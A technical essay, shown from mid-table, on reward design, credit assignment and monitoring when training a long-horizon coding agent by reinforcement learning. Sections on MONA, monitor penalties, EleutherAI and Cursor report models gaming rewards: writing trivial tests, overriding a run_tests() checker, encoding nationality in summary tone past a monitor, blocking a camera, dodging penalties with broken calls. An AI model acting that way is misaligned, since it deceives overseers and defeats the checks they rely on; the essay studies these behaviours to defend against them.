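| Discount factor | Success after 100 calls | 100 valid calls | Success after 500 calls | 500 valid calls |
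|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 10 | 55 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 33.4 | 39.4 |
| 0.99 | 4.1 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 9.9 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the valid calls are worth more than success on the shorter task and about 27 times as much as success on the longer one.

Discounting changes what the agent learns to do early on. Suppose it could use its first calls to try unfamiliar commands and learn how the project works. Five of those calls would be invalid, but its chance of passing the suite would rise by 10 percentage points. Without discounting, this exploration would gain 1.1 in expected reward and lose 0.5 for the invalid calls, so training would encourage it. With γ = 0.99, the gain shrinks to about 0.41 while the loss hardly changes, so training would discourage it.

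A larger success weight can't correct this for every call. A weight of 30 would be worth about 11 at the first call but 30 at the last, so the agent would make the same trade-off differently at different points in the task.

The designer also has to know what the training program counts as a step. Feng, Xue and colleagues note in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) that an episode in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, can include 50 steps and over 20,000 tokens. Over an episode of that length, a final reward keeps about 95 per cent of its value at the first step if the program discounts by 0.999 per step, but only about two billionths if it discounts by 0.999 per token.

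Standard GRPO with a single final reward avoids the problem because it gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. Methods that credit individual steps often discount later rewards, because the return from an early step depends on everything the agent does afterwards, which makes it a noisy measure of that step. A lower discount factor removes much of the noise by giving less weight to distant rewards, including the one the designer cares about most.

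### Separate value estimates

A designer can give each reward its own discount factor. The critic then makes two predictions at each step, one for the small rewards over a short span and one for the final reward over a long span. Training adds the two advantages:

Aₜ = Aₜ(small rewards, γ = 0.95) + Aₜ(final reward, γ = 1).

At the first call, 100 valid calls are now worth about 2 and success is worth 11. On the 500-call task, the valid calls are still worth about 2, but success is worth 55.

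Game-playing agents used this idea before language-model agents did. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda and colleagues at OpenAI trained an agent on Montezuma's Revenge, a game where points are rare. The agent earned a small extra reward for reaching unfamiliar screens. Its critic had one output for game points, with a discount factor of 0.999, and another for novelty, with a factor of 0.99. Raising the factor for points from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the results, but raising the factor for novelty as well made them worse.

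DeepMind's Agent57 (2020) estimated the two kinds of reward with separate networks. It learned a family of policies with different discount factors and different weights on exploration, and a simple selection algorithm chose which policy to use during training. It was the first agent to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a widely used Atari benchmark.

Adding a second output to the critic takes little computation if the training method already has one. GRPO has no critic, so its users would have to train one. Using two discount factors can also make an agent's preferences inconsistent over time. Suppose that from call 90 the coding agent can either make ten valid calls or make ten invalid ones while attempting a fix that raises its chance of success by 5 percentage points. At the first call, the agent values the valid calls at less than 0.01 and the fix at 0.55, so it prefers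 the fix. By call 90, it values the valid calls at 0.80 and prefers them.

### Comparing steps taken from the same state

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, calls credit assignment the core bottleneck in training language models by reinforcement learning and argues that it is qualitatively harder in tasks with many turns. The direct way to judge a call is to restart the task from that point many times with different calls, but this takes far too much computation on long tasks. Feng and colleagues instead look for such comparisons among the attempts that GRPO has already sampled. Their method, GiGPO (Group-in-Group Policy Optimization), needs no critic.

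GiGPO first gives each attempt its usual GRPO advantage. It then searches all the attempts at a task for moments when the environment was in exactly the same state, such as the same page of a shopping site. The actions taken from that state form a second, smaller group. For each action, the method calculates the discounted return R from that step onwards and compares it with the group:

A_step = (R − mean R in the group) / F,

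A = A_attempt + ω·A_step.

F is either the group's standard deviation or simply 1, and Feng and colleagues set ω to 1 without tuning it.

The GiGPO paper gives an example from WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.1 million products. In one attempt, the agent reaches a page of search results, opens the second item, finds it is wrong, goes back, opens the first item and buys it successfully. In another, it goes from the same results to the next page and never finds the product. GiGPO ranks opening the first item highest, then opening the second, then moving to the next page.

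The ranking of the two items depends entirely on discounting. Suppose success gives a reward of 1, γ is 0.95, and the purchase comes one step after opening the right item. The three returns are then 0.95, 0.86 and 0. If the method divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are +0.81, +0.60 and −1.41. Because the agent recovered from its mistake, opening the wrong item gets almost as much credit as opening the right one. With γ = 1, the two clicks would get equal credit.

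Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of two sizes on ALFWorld and WebShop, with eight attempts per task. The table gives success rates averaged over three training runs.

| Training | ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | ALFWorld, 7 billion | WebShop, 1.5 billion | WebShop, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 14.8% | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| PPO, which uses a critic | 54.4% | 80.4% | 51.5% | 68.7% |
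| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO, F = standard deviation | 86.7% | 90.8% | 65.0% | 72.8% |
| GiGPO, F = 1 | 86.1% | 90.2% | 67.4% | 75.2% |

The gains over GRPO range from 6.7 to 13.9 percentage points. Removing either half of the advantage made the smaller model clearly worse. The extra calculations added 0.54 seconds, or about 0.15 per cent, to a training step that otherwise took about 363 seconds. The paper's figure of less than 0.002 per cent seems to be a fraction written as a percentage.

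GiGPO needs repeated states. In these ALFWorld attempts, more than 65 per cent of the states occurred more than once, partly because an untrained agent loops through the same actions. If no state recurs, the method becomes ordinary GRPO. Feng and colleagues suggest grouping similar states instead of identical ones, but leave this for later work.

The coding agent's attempts would share few states after the first edits. Even before then, two attempts can have the same files although only one agent has read the right module. This difference matters less when the agent sees little of its own history. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (October 2026) used prompts containing only the last two pairs of observations and actions. Its experiments had limits of 50 steps for ALFWorld and 15 for WebShop, so the evidence covers much shorter tasks than the coding agent's.

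A fixed ω also gives every step comparison the same weight, even those that cover only two or three actions. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead sets the mix of attempt-level and step-level credit for each decision, based on how improbable the agent's response was compared with its other responses in the same attempt. It reports the highest average success rates on these two benchmarks among the methods it compared.

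### Separate credit for planning and execution

Another way to shorten the span is to divide the task into parts and judge each one separately. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues introduced ArCHer, which did this with conversational turns. A critic learned how much each turn contributed to the final result, and a second learning process used that estimate to train the model's choice of tokens within the turn. The researchers reported that ArCHer needed about a hundredth as much interaction as earlier methods that learned only from fresh attempts, but it required additional value networks.

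*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent decide where each subgoal starts and ends. At every turn, the model writes whether it will keep or switch its current subgoal, then the subgoal, then an action. One model makes all three decisions, but each decision gets its own advantage estimate.

The method uses two value estimates. V_high predicts the return when the agent is about to choose a new subgoal, and V_low predicts it when the agent continues with the current one. For a subgoal that lasts L turns and earns a discounted total of r̃, the planner's basic signal is

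r̃ + γᴸ·V_high(when the next subgoal starts) − V_high(when this one started).

The executor's signal for a single action is

r + γ·V(next turn) − V_low(this turn),

where V is V_low within a subgoal and V_high at its end. In both cases the method also adds later differences of the same kind with shrinking weights. The executor's sum stops at the end of the subgoal, so each action gets credit over a short span, while V_high carries information about the rest of the task.

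The switching decision has the advantage

(q − β)·(V_high − V_low),

where q is 1 for a switch and 0 for keeping the subgoal, and β is the probability the model gave to switching.

Suppose the coding agent works on the subgoal "write a valid file" from call 21 to call 40 without earning any reward. If V_high rises from 0.20 to 0.35 over those calls and γ is 1, choosing that subgoal gets a basic signal of +0.15. If one edit lowers V_low from 0.25 to 0.15, that edit gets −0.10, even if the attempt later succeeds. At call 30, suppose V_high is 0.30, V_low is 0.22, and the model gives switching a probability of 0.25. Switching then gets +0.06 and keeping the subgoal gets −0.02. These signals resemble potential-based shaping with a learned measure of progress, so their accuracy depends on the critic's accuracy.

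HiPER solved 97.4 per cent of ALFWorld tasks and 83.3 per cent of WebShop tasks with the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 90.8 and 75.2 per cent for GiGPO. But HiPER also used a different prompt, so Peng and colleagues measured the prompt's effect by giving the other methods the same keep-or-switch format. The table shows ALFWorld results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with subgoals |
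|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| HiPER | – | 95.3% |

When GiGPO uses the same subgoal prompt as HiPER, HiPER's lead falls from 8.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Peng and colleagues also point to large gains on tasks with several dependent parts, such as finding two objects and putting both away. On that type of task, GiGPO with that prompt scored 92.9 per cent and HiPER 91.3 per cent. HiPER's clearest remaining advantage was on tasks that involve cooling an object.

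HiPER also depends on a small penalty that the researchers set by hand. The agent receives it at each turn when it keeps its subgoal, which stops it from using one subgoal for the whole episode. Without the penalty, success fell from 95.3 to 76.6 per cent, below PPO with the same prompt. Penalties from 0.1 to 0.5 all gave success rates above 90 per cent. The best value was 0.3, compared with a reward of 10 for success. Over 100 calls, that penalty could total 30 before discounting, so the coding agent's designer would have to reduce it.

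HiPER also needs a critic, although one network can provide both value estimates. It used about 0.8 per cent more memory per GPU than PPO, which already has a critic. A critic smaller than the agent can work. The 7-billion-parameter agent scored 96.1 per cent on ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter critic. Reducing the critic to 0.5 billion parameters hurt the 1.5-billion-parameter agent more, lowering its score to 87.5 per cent.

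### Judging steps from the outcome

After an attempt succeeds, the agent's own model can help judge which steps mattered. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes HCAPO (Hindsight Credit Assignment Policy Optimization), which adds the successful outcome to the prompt and calculates the probability the model then assigns to each past action.

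In the original theory of hindsight credit, the credit for an action depends on the ratio

(probability of the action given the outcome) / (original probability of the action).

A ratio above 1 means that knowing the outcome makes the action look more likely. Tan and colleagues replace the ratio's denominator with the average hindsight probability of all the actions in the attempt, using probabilities averaged over tokens. They limit the ratio to a fixed range and multiply it by the discounted final reward. They then normalise the result across the group and add it to the usual GRPO advantage. In successful attempts, they set negative hindsight adjustments to zero so that a low ratio can't reduce an action's ordinary credit.

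The replacement seems to favour routine actions. Suppose the probability that the coding agent lists the files is 0.9, both beforehand and in hindsight. The original ratio is 1, so the action gets no extra credit. But if the average hindsight probability in the attempt is 0.45, HCAPO's ratio is 2, and the action does get extra credit. Now suppose an unusual edit that fixes the export has a probability of 0.05 beforehand and 0.30 in hindsight. The original ratio is 6, but HCAPO's is 0.67, so HCAPO gives this crucial edit no extra credit.

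HCAPO still did well on the benchmarks. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it succeeded on 73.8 per cent of WebShop tasks, compared with 66.1 per cent for GRPO, and on 91.4 per cent of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 77.6 per cent. Spreading credit over neighbouring steps raised its ALFWorld figure to 96.9 per cent. The GRPO figures match those in Feng and colleagues' paper, where the two versions of GiGPO reached 72.8 and 75.2 per cent on WebShop and about 90 per cent on ALFWorld. Without the spreading, HCAPO performed about as well as GiGPO.

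HCAPO has the model process every action again with the outcome in the prompt, so on a 100-call task it must score 100 more responses for each attempt it checks. It doesn't need repeated states, a critic or a second model.

GRPO, GiGPO and HCAPO learn nothing when all eight attempts fail and the suite provides the only reward. A critic like HiPER's can still distinguish between calls in those attempts if it has learned from successes on other tasks.

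### Stopping later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps

Better credit assignment over long spans also makes it easier for agents to learn long schemes. Suppose the coding agent changes a configuration file at call 10, which causes the test suite to skip its hardest assertions at call 100. A method that traces success back to its causes would reinforce the change at call 10.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing that connection. They work at Google DeepMind, and the name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action to maximise its immediate reward plus the expected rewards after it. MONA trains each action to maximise only

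immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn to act for the long term, but only in ways whose value the overseer can see in advance. If changing the configuration file at call 10 looks pointless or suspicious, the agent gains nothing from it, even if it leads to a perfect score at call 100.

The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to get the undeserved reward. The overseer only has to avoid approving of the first step, and doesn't need to recognise the scheme it belongs to.

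The MONA paper compared its method with ordinary training in three settings. Both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards affected earlier steps.

In the first setting, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests that were easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that it hadn't seen. Across ten training runs of each method, the model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

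For example, suppose thorough tests score 0.90 for correctness and lead to code that scores 0.50, while simple tests score 0.85 and lead to code that scores 1.00. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so it favours the simple tests, 1.85 to 1.40. MONA counts only the score for the tests, so it favours the thorough ones. It would also favour the simple tests if they scored higher for correctness, so the designer still has to get the reward for the tests right.

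In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the new text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's finances predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and the monitor rarely flagged this. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its decisions.

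The third setting was a small grid in which an agent earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both boxes into the hole. With MONA, the agent delivered one box and did not block the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results for a neural-network version from the original team's released data. Ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5 per cent of episodes, while MONA with perfect approval led to no cheating and to the intended behaviour in 99.9 per cent.

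### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA can't learn from results that its overseer failed to foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. The move turned out to be brilliant, but it looked like a blunder to experts, so an overseer would probably not have approved it.

The quality of the approval therefore limits what the agent can do. When the researchers added noise to a perfect approval signal in the grid, the agent had to plan over more steps to do the task well, but planning over too many brought back the cheating. Even with a lot of noise, some planning lengths gave good performance without cheating, but a designer would have to find them.

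The approval also can't depend on an action's actual results. The researchers tested this in the loan setting by having a frozen copy of the model make the decision and using the result as approval for the summary. The trained model learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected decisions again. The coding agent's designer could make the same mistake by approving a design only if a second agent can add another file format to it, because the first agent could learn to leave hints that help only the second. Farquhar and colleagues similarly criticize rating advice after simulating its consequences, as RLHS does, although such ratings can reduce gaming within a single response.

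Heath replaced the perfect approval in the grid with predictions from two small trained classifiers. His best run produced no cheating, but the agent did the task as intended in only 11.9 per cent of episodes. He trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most configurations only once. An agent that nearly always fails has little chance to cheat, so this result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

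MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take one step. In the programming setting, the model could still write code that hard-coded the expected answer for each test. The designer therefore has to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge. For the coding agent, treating each call as a step would require 100 approvals per attempt, and the agent could learn to exploit any of them. Treating ten calls as one step would require ten approvals but would allow hacks that fit within those ten calls.

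MONA's drawback is especially serious when the final reward is verifiable. Passing the hidden test suite would directly reinforce only the last step, and the agent would have to learn everything before it from an overseer's judgement, which loses most of the benefit of having a program check the result. Farquhar and colleagues themselves advised against using MONA for the systems of 2025 and recommended better monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable and the designer doesn't trust the monitor to find them all.

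I think this approach would be most useful for the coding agent if applied to only some of its calls. If the agent writes its own tests or a summary for the reviewer model, the designer can reward those calls only for their own quality and stop the final reward from reaching them. The designer would still use the hidden suite to train the calls that build the export. This extends the result of two-step experiments to a much longer task, but it removes the agent's incentive to write easy tests or a misleading summary to earn a later reward.

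## Testing the design and watching the training run

Before training, a designer can find many faults in a reward by inventing a few episodes and adding up what each would earn. The episodes should include good work, lazy work and cheating. The designer ranks them as the software's owners would, then checks whether the totals give the same ranking.

### Scoring episodes by hand

Suppose the coding agent earns 0.05 for each hidden assertion that passes at the end and 3.6 for passing all 20. If a monitor flags an attempt for faking exports, the agent loses the rewards for assertions and success and receives a penalty of 5. The designer is choosing between rewards of 0.10 and 0.01 for each valid call.

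| Attempt | Total at 0.10 per call | Total at 0.01 per call |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a working export in 40 valid calls | 8.60 | 5.00 |
| Gets 15 assertions to pass in 90 valid calls | 9.75 | 1.65 |
| Stops after 5 valid calls and reports that it can't finish | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Opens the same file 100 times | 10.00 | 1.00 |
| Fakes the export in 90 valid calls and is flagged | 4.00 | −4.10 |

The owners would rank the working export first, the partial one second and the fake last, with no preference between the two attempts that produce nothing. With a reward of 0.10 per call, the agent earns most by opening one file 100 times. It also earns more from a fake that the monitor catches than from admitting it can't finish. With a reward of 0.01 per call, the totals match the owners' ranking.

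*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns this comparison into a number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. If P pairs of episodes are in the right order and Q are in the wrong order, and there are no ties, the coefficient is

(P − Q) / (P + Q).

The owners have a preference in nine of the ten pairs. The higher call reward gets five of those nine right and scores 0.11, while the lower one gets all nine right and scores 1. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives a fuller formula that adjusts for ties, and applies it to a reward together with its discount factor. The coefficient counts every pair equally, so a reward that gets one pair wrong still scores 0.78, even if that pair compares a fake with an honest failure. The designer should therefore check the most serious pairs individually.

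Five episodes can't prove that a reward is sound. For example, an attempt that gets ten assertions to pass in 20 valid calls earns 0.70 at the lower call reward, which is less than the attempt that only opens a file earns. The designer should add that case to the set and cut the call reward again.

Ranking the attempts in the right order may not be enough under GRPO either, because GRPO reinforces any attempt that scores above the group's average. With the lower call reward, if the five attempts formed a group, the fake's penalty would pull the average down to 0.72. The attempt that opens the same file 100 times would then get a small positive advantage of about 0.10.

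### Sanity checks from self-driving cars

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to train self-driving cars. For nine of them, they could calculate the total reward for a car that crashes halfway to its destination and for one that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crashing car more. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives an example in which a car earns 1 for each stretch of road it covers and loses 1 for crashing. If it covers four stretches and crashes, it finishes with 3, while a parked car gets 0.

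A reward can also rank these outcomes correctly and still encourage too much risk. In another of Knox's examples, reaching the destination earns 10, crashing costs 50 and staying parked earns 0. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 4, so the reward favours driving, as it would for any crash rate below one trip in six. When Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even point for the nine published rewards, none required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was designed for a racing game, so real-world safety isn't a fair standard for it.

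The same calculation applies to faking the export. At 0.01 per call, a fake gets a reward of 5.50 if the monitor misses it and −4.10 if the monitor catches it. Faking has a higher average reward than an honest stop unless the monitor catches at least 57 per cent of fakes. At 0.10 per call, faking has the higher reward even if the monitor catches every fake. A better test suite, with new user accounts created after the agent finishes, would remove this particular fake.

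Knox and colleagues propose eight checks. Failing any of the first four shows a fault in the reward, while failing any of the other four is a warning. The questions in the table adapt the checks to the coding agent.

| Check | Question for the designer |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does any reward pay for a way of working instead of a result, without a guarantee that the best policy stays the same? |
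| Order of preference | Does a clearly better attempt ever earn less? |
| Risk tolerance | How often must the monitor catch fakes before an honest stop pays more? |
| Loopholes | If the designer edits the bad behaviour out of a recorded attempt, does its reward fall? |
| Missing outcomes | Would the reward change if users could download each other's data? |
| Redundant outcomes | Do two rewards pay for the same repair? |
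| Trial and error | Did the designer change the reward because it measured the wrong thing, or only because training looked better? |
| Incomplete description | Has the designer written down the discount factor, the call limit and everything that ends an episode? |

### How experts overfit their rewards

For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92 per cent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 people with research experience or advanced training in the field, most of them PhD students, design a reward for a small game. The agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its real score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. Participants chose four reward values,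 one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

For 53 per cent of participants, the submitted reward failed to express the task when the food and water were far apart. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Under this reward, staying by the water and drinking, which can earn 0.3 at almost every step, was better than making the trip to the food. Each number still seems reasonable alone. In their spoken comments, 83 per cent of participants ranked how good each state was, while only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up over time. Adding up the reward over whole episodes by hand catches this mistake.

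Participants also overfitted their rewards, tuning them to one training setup. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layout, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard training algorithms. One participant's early reward led to a score of about 138,000 over 5,000 training episodes with one algorithm, while the one they submitted led to about 1,000. This is a broad definition of overfitting, since the researchers didn't test the rewards with each participant's own settings. But a larger experiment supports the result. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well an agent performed after training on them. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking (correlation 0.07).

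Both results come from one simple game, but they suggest that the coding agent's designer should compare the rewards again after changing the training method or the model, because the reward that worked best before may no longer do so.

### What to plot during training

Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one that defines the task and one that the designer can adjust to help the agent learn. Knox suggests plotting the agent's total reward under both on the same graph. If the adjustable reward keeps rising while the task reward stalls or falls, the agent is learning to earn the adjustable reward instead of doing the task.

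For the coding agent, the designer should plot valid calls, assertions, full passes and the reviewer's score separately, because a rising total can hide a fall in the one that matters. The designer should also plot a measure of success that never affects the reward, such as results from a second export suite run on repositories kept out of training. With 400 independent attempts and a true success rate of 10 per cent, the measured rate will usually be within 3 percentage points of the true one. If the designer repeatedly uses this second suite to choose between versions of the agent, the choices will start to favour versions that benefit from the suite's flaws. A third suite, used only at the end, guards against this.

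EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test environment in which each coding problem has two checkers, a deliberately weakened one that supplies the reward and a secure one that doesn't. The difference between their scores measures hacking imperfectly, because an honest attempt with a bug can also pass the weaker checker and fail the secure one. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) reports that a more capable monitor model is better at telling hacks from honest mistakes.

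The table lists signs of trouble, their likely causes and what to do about them.

| Sign | Likely causes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Small rewards rise while success stays flat | The agent is farming them, or it succeeds too rarely to learn from the final reward | Read the failed attempts that earned most. If they repeat themselves, reward net progress or reward each milestone once. If they are honest, use easier tasks. |
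| Episodes grow longer | Extra calls earn a reward, the agent has lost track of its earlier work, or it is solving harder tasks | Compare success rates at each length. Remove rewards for extra calls, or repair the agent's memory. |
| The rare reward suddenly jumps | The agent has found a false pass, or it has mastered the last missing subgoal | Run the new passes through the independent suite. If they fail, repair the check and restart from weights saved before the jump. |
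| One reward dominates the variance | It has a larger scale, or its scores are noisier | Normalise the rewards separately before applying weights, and reduce the weight of a noisy one. |
| A useful action becomes rare | The agent avoids losing reward by not acting | Count avoidance as a failure when the task calls for action. |
| The monitor flags fewer attempts | The agent cheats less, or hides it better | Have people read a random sample of attempts that the monitor passed. |

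A sudden jump in the rare reward can come from real progress or from the agent exploiting the reward, and it is hard to tell which without an independent measure. Restarting from earlier weights matters because the agent can keep a behavior after the reward that produced it is removed.

While training its Composer model, Cursor based part of the reward on the model's edits. The model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making useful but risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed this by monitoring how often the model edited code, and changed the reward. It had also found that the model could avoid a negative reward by making broken tool calls, and fixed this by counting those calls as failures.

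KL divergence from the original model is a poor warning sign of reward hacking, though it is commonly plotted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that a policy can adopt a trick such as flattery with little effect on its overall divergence. The survey also describes Evaluator Stress Tests, which alter the agent's outputs during training and measure how the score changes. For the export, the designer could reformat the code in one copy and break the date filter in another. If the reviewer model's score changes more for the reformatted copy than for the broken one, recent gains in that score are weak evidence that the agent's work has improved.

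### Penalising or discarding suspect attempts

Once a monitor flags an attempt, the designer can penalise it or leave it out of the weight update. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark from 2025, compares the two options. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 992 programming problems. They told the model in the prompt that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate its solution, but not that it could replace the function. A model that defined its own `run_tests()` could pass without solving the problem.

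The untrained model tried this in 0.09 per cent of responses. With no intervention, the model learned the trick in every training run within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, the models cheated in 79 per cent of test responses, and in another 14 per cent they replaced the function even though their answer was correct.

The researchers then tried penalties and discarding with five monitors, running each combination three times. One monitor was always right, two were versions of it with 10 or 30 per cent of their verdicts reversed, one was a probe (a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity), and one was a language model used as a judge. With the perfect monitor, cheating fell to about zero under penalties and 0.9 per cent under discarding. Both methods produced models that solved more problems than a model trained with no loophole, and the researchers couldn't explain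 why.

With imperfect monitors, penalising suspect attempts prevented cheating better than discarding them. Across all five monitors, cheating rose above 20 per cent in four runs that used discarding but only one that used penalties. Discarding did less damage to programming ability, but the difference was small, at about 2.3 percentage points after allowing for the monitor's accuracy (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3).

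More accurate monitors led to better programming, probably because they flagged honest work less often. If 1 per cent of attempts are fakes and a monitor correctly classifies 90 per cent of both fakes and honest attempts, about 92 per cent of its flags are wrong. But accuracy was a poor guide to how well a monitor prevented cheating. The probe was right only about 80 per cent of the time, yet penalties based on it eliminated cheating. Penalties based on the 90 per cent monitor left cheating at an average of 15 per cent, because one of its three runs learned to cheat. The judge was right only about half the time during training but flagged about 85 to 95 per cent of cheating. Penalties based on it still reduced cheating, but two of the three runs that discarded the attempts it flagged learned to cheat.

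The failed run with the 90 per cent monitor shows how a penalty can be too small. A correct answer earned 3 and correct formatting earned 0.5. Flagged attempts kept both rewards but paid a penalty of 3. Since the monitor caught nine cheats in ten, cheating earned an average of

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8,

while an honest wrong answer earned only 0.5. Training therefore favoured cheating over honest failure. Under this rule, the penalty has to exceed the success reward divided by the share of cheats caught, here 3 / 0.9, or about 3.33. The researchers suggest 4, which would reduce the average for cheating to −0.10, but would also punish honest attempts harder when the monitor flags them by mistake.

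Discarding attempts failed when a monitor removed most of the batch, because the few cheats it missed made up a large share of the remaining successful attempts. Each then had a strong effect on the weights, and cheating spread within a few steps. A designer who discards attempts should plot the share removed and pause training if it rises sharply.

The researchers raise the possibility that some models also learned to exploit the monitor. The judge was less accurate on long responses, and in one run the average response grew to over 1,000 tokens as cheating spread, far longer than in other runs. In a run that used the probe, later responses contained more comments, including some that misdescribed the code. In runs where cheating spread, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points from start to end. There were too few such runs to show that the models were evading the monitors.

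The benchmark used a small model that gave one short response per problem, without tools. The coding agent's monitor has to read up to 100 calls, so a weakness on long inputs would matter more there. The designer can test for this weakness before training by hiding the same fake in a short attempt and a long one.

### When a trial run shows no gaming

EleutherAI had trouble getting models to game their rewards. Its environment has about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, from adding a particular comment to altering the inputs the checker uses to calculate the right answer. The team focused on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. In many variations of reinforcement learning, these models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the team prompted them to look for exploits. In one run, the hacking measure rose about five times more slowly than the reward, and much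 of the apparent hacking was honest but faulty code.

The team then trained models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 per cent. Without being asked, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25 per cent of cases and Qwen did so in fewer than 5 per cent.

A model from the same Qwen family cheated in every unprotected run of *Steering RL Training*, so the model family alone can't explain the difference. That benchmark had one trick that worked on every problem, while EleutherAI divided its problems among many exploits, some of them difficult. This may be why the model learned to cheat faster in *Steering RL Training*, but the two projects also used different prompts and training settings, and neither varied the number of exploits while keeping everything else the same.

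A clean trial run is therefore weak evidence about the full training run, particularly if the designer changes the model or the tasks in between. EleutherAI plans to test "canaries", which are problems with an easy exploit, placed in the evaluation set to reveal whether a model has started to look for exploits. For the export task, a canary could be a repository in which the agent can edit the test results. Canaries should never contribute to the reward, because they would then teach the behaviour they are meant to detect.

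### Appeals, growing test suites and random audits

One speculative idea for reducing gaming is to let an agent appeal when a task is impossible. If the file that defines the user records is missing from the repository, the coding agent can earn the success reward only by cheating. It could instead suspend the attempt, name the missing file and ask a separate checker to confirm the problem. If the checker agrees, the attempt doesn't count, and the designer learns that the task is broken.

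Agents might then appeal whenever a task is hard. To discourage this, the agent would state the probability *p* that its appeal will succeed, and pay a penalty of

(p − result)²,

where the result is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance is 30 per cent, stating 0.3 costs 0.21 on average and stating 0.9 costs 0.57, so the agent does best by being honest. This rule rewards accurate confidence, not useful appeals. An agent that files a hopeless appeal and gives it a probability of 0 pays nothing, so the designer would also need to limit appeals. An agent might also avoid the penalty by never appealing. The training program could counter that by sometimes requiring an estimate from an agent that hasn't appealed, and by including tasks that it knows are impossible.

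Designers could also update the verifier whenever someone finds a hack. It would keep an archive of past tricks and write tests for them, so the agent would have to find a new one. But a verifier trained to find faults may start to fail good work by reading the instructions in ways nobody intended. The export agent might respond by filling its code with unnecessary checks. Allowing appeals against the verifier could limit this, as could requiring each new test to cite the part of the instructions it enforces.

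The agent and verifier could also develop the same blind spot, with both missing that the export ignores deleted accounts. Random audits are meant to catch such cases. If a more thorough reviewer examines 1 per cent of passing attempts, it has about a 63 per cent chance of examining at least one false pass when there are 100, and over 99 per cent when there are 500. But a reviewer with the same blind spot would approve every false pass it examined, and a second reviewer added to check the first could share the blind spot too. People would have to settle the hardest cases, and they can label far fewer attempts than the agent can generate. An agent that could alter the records passed between reviewers would evade all these checks.
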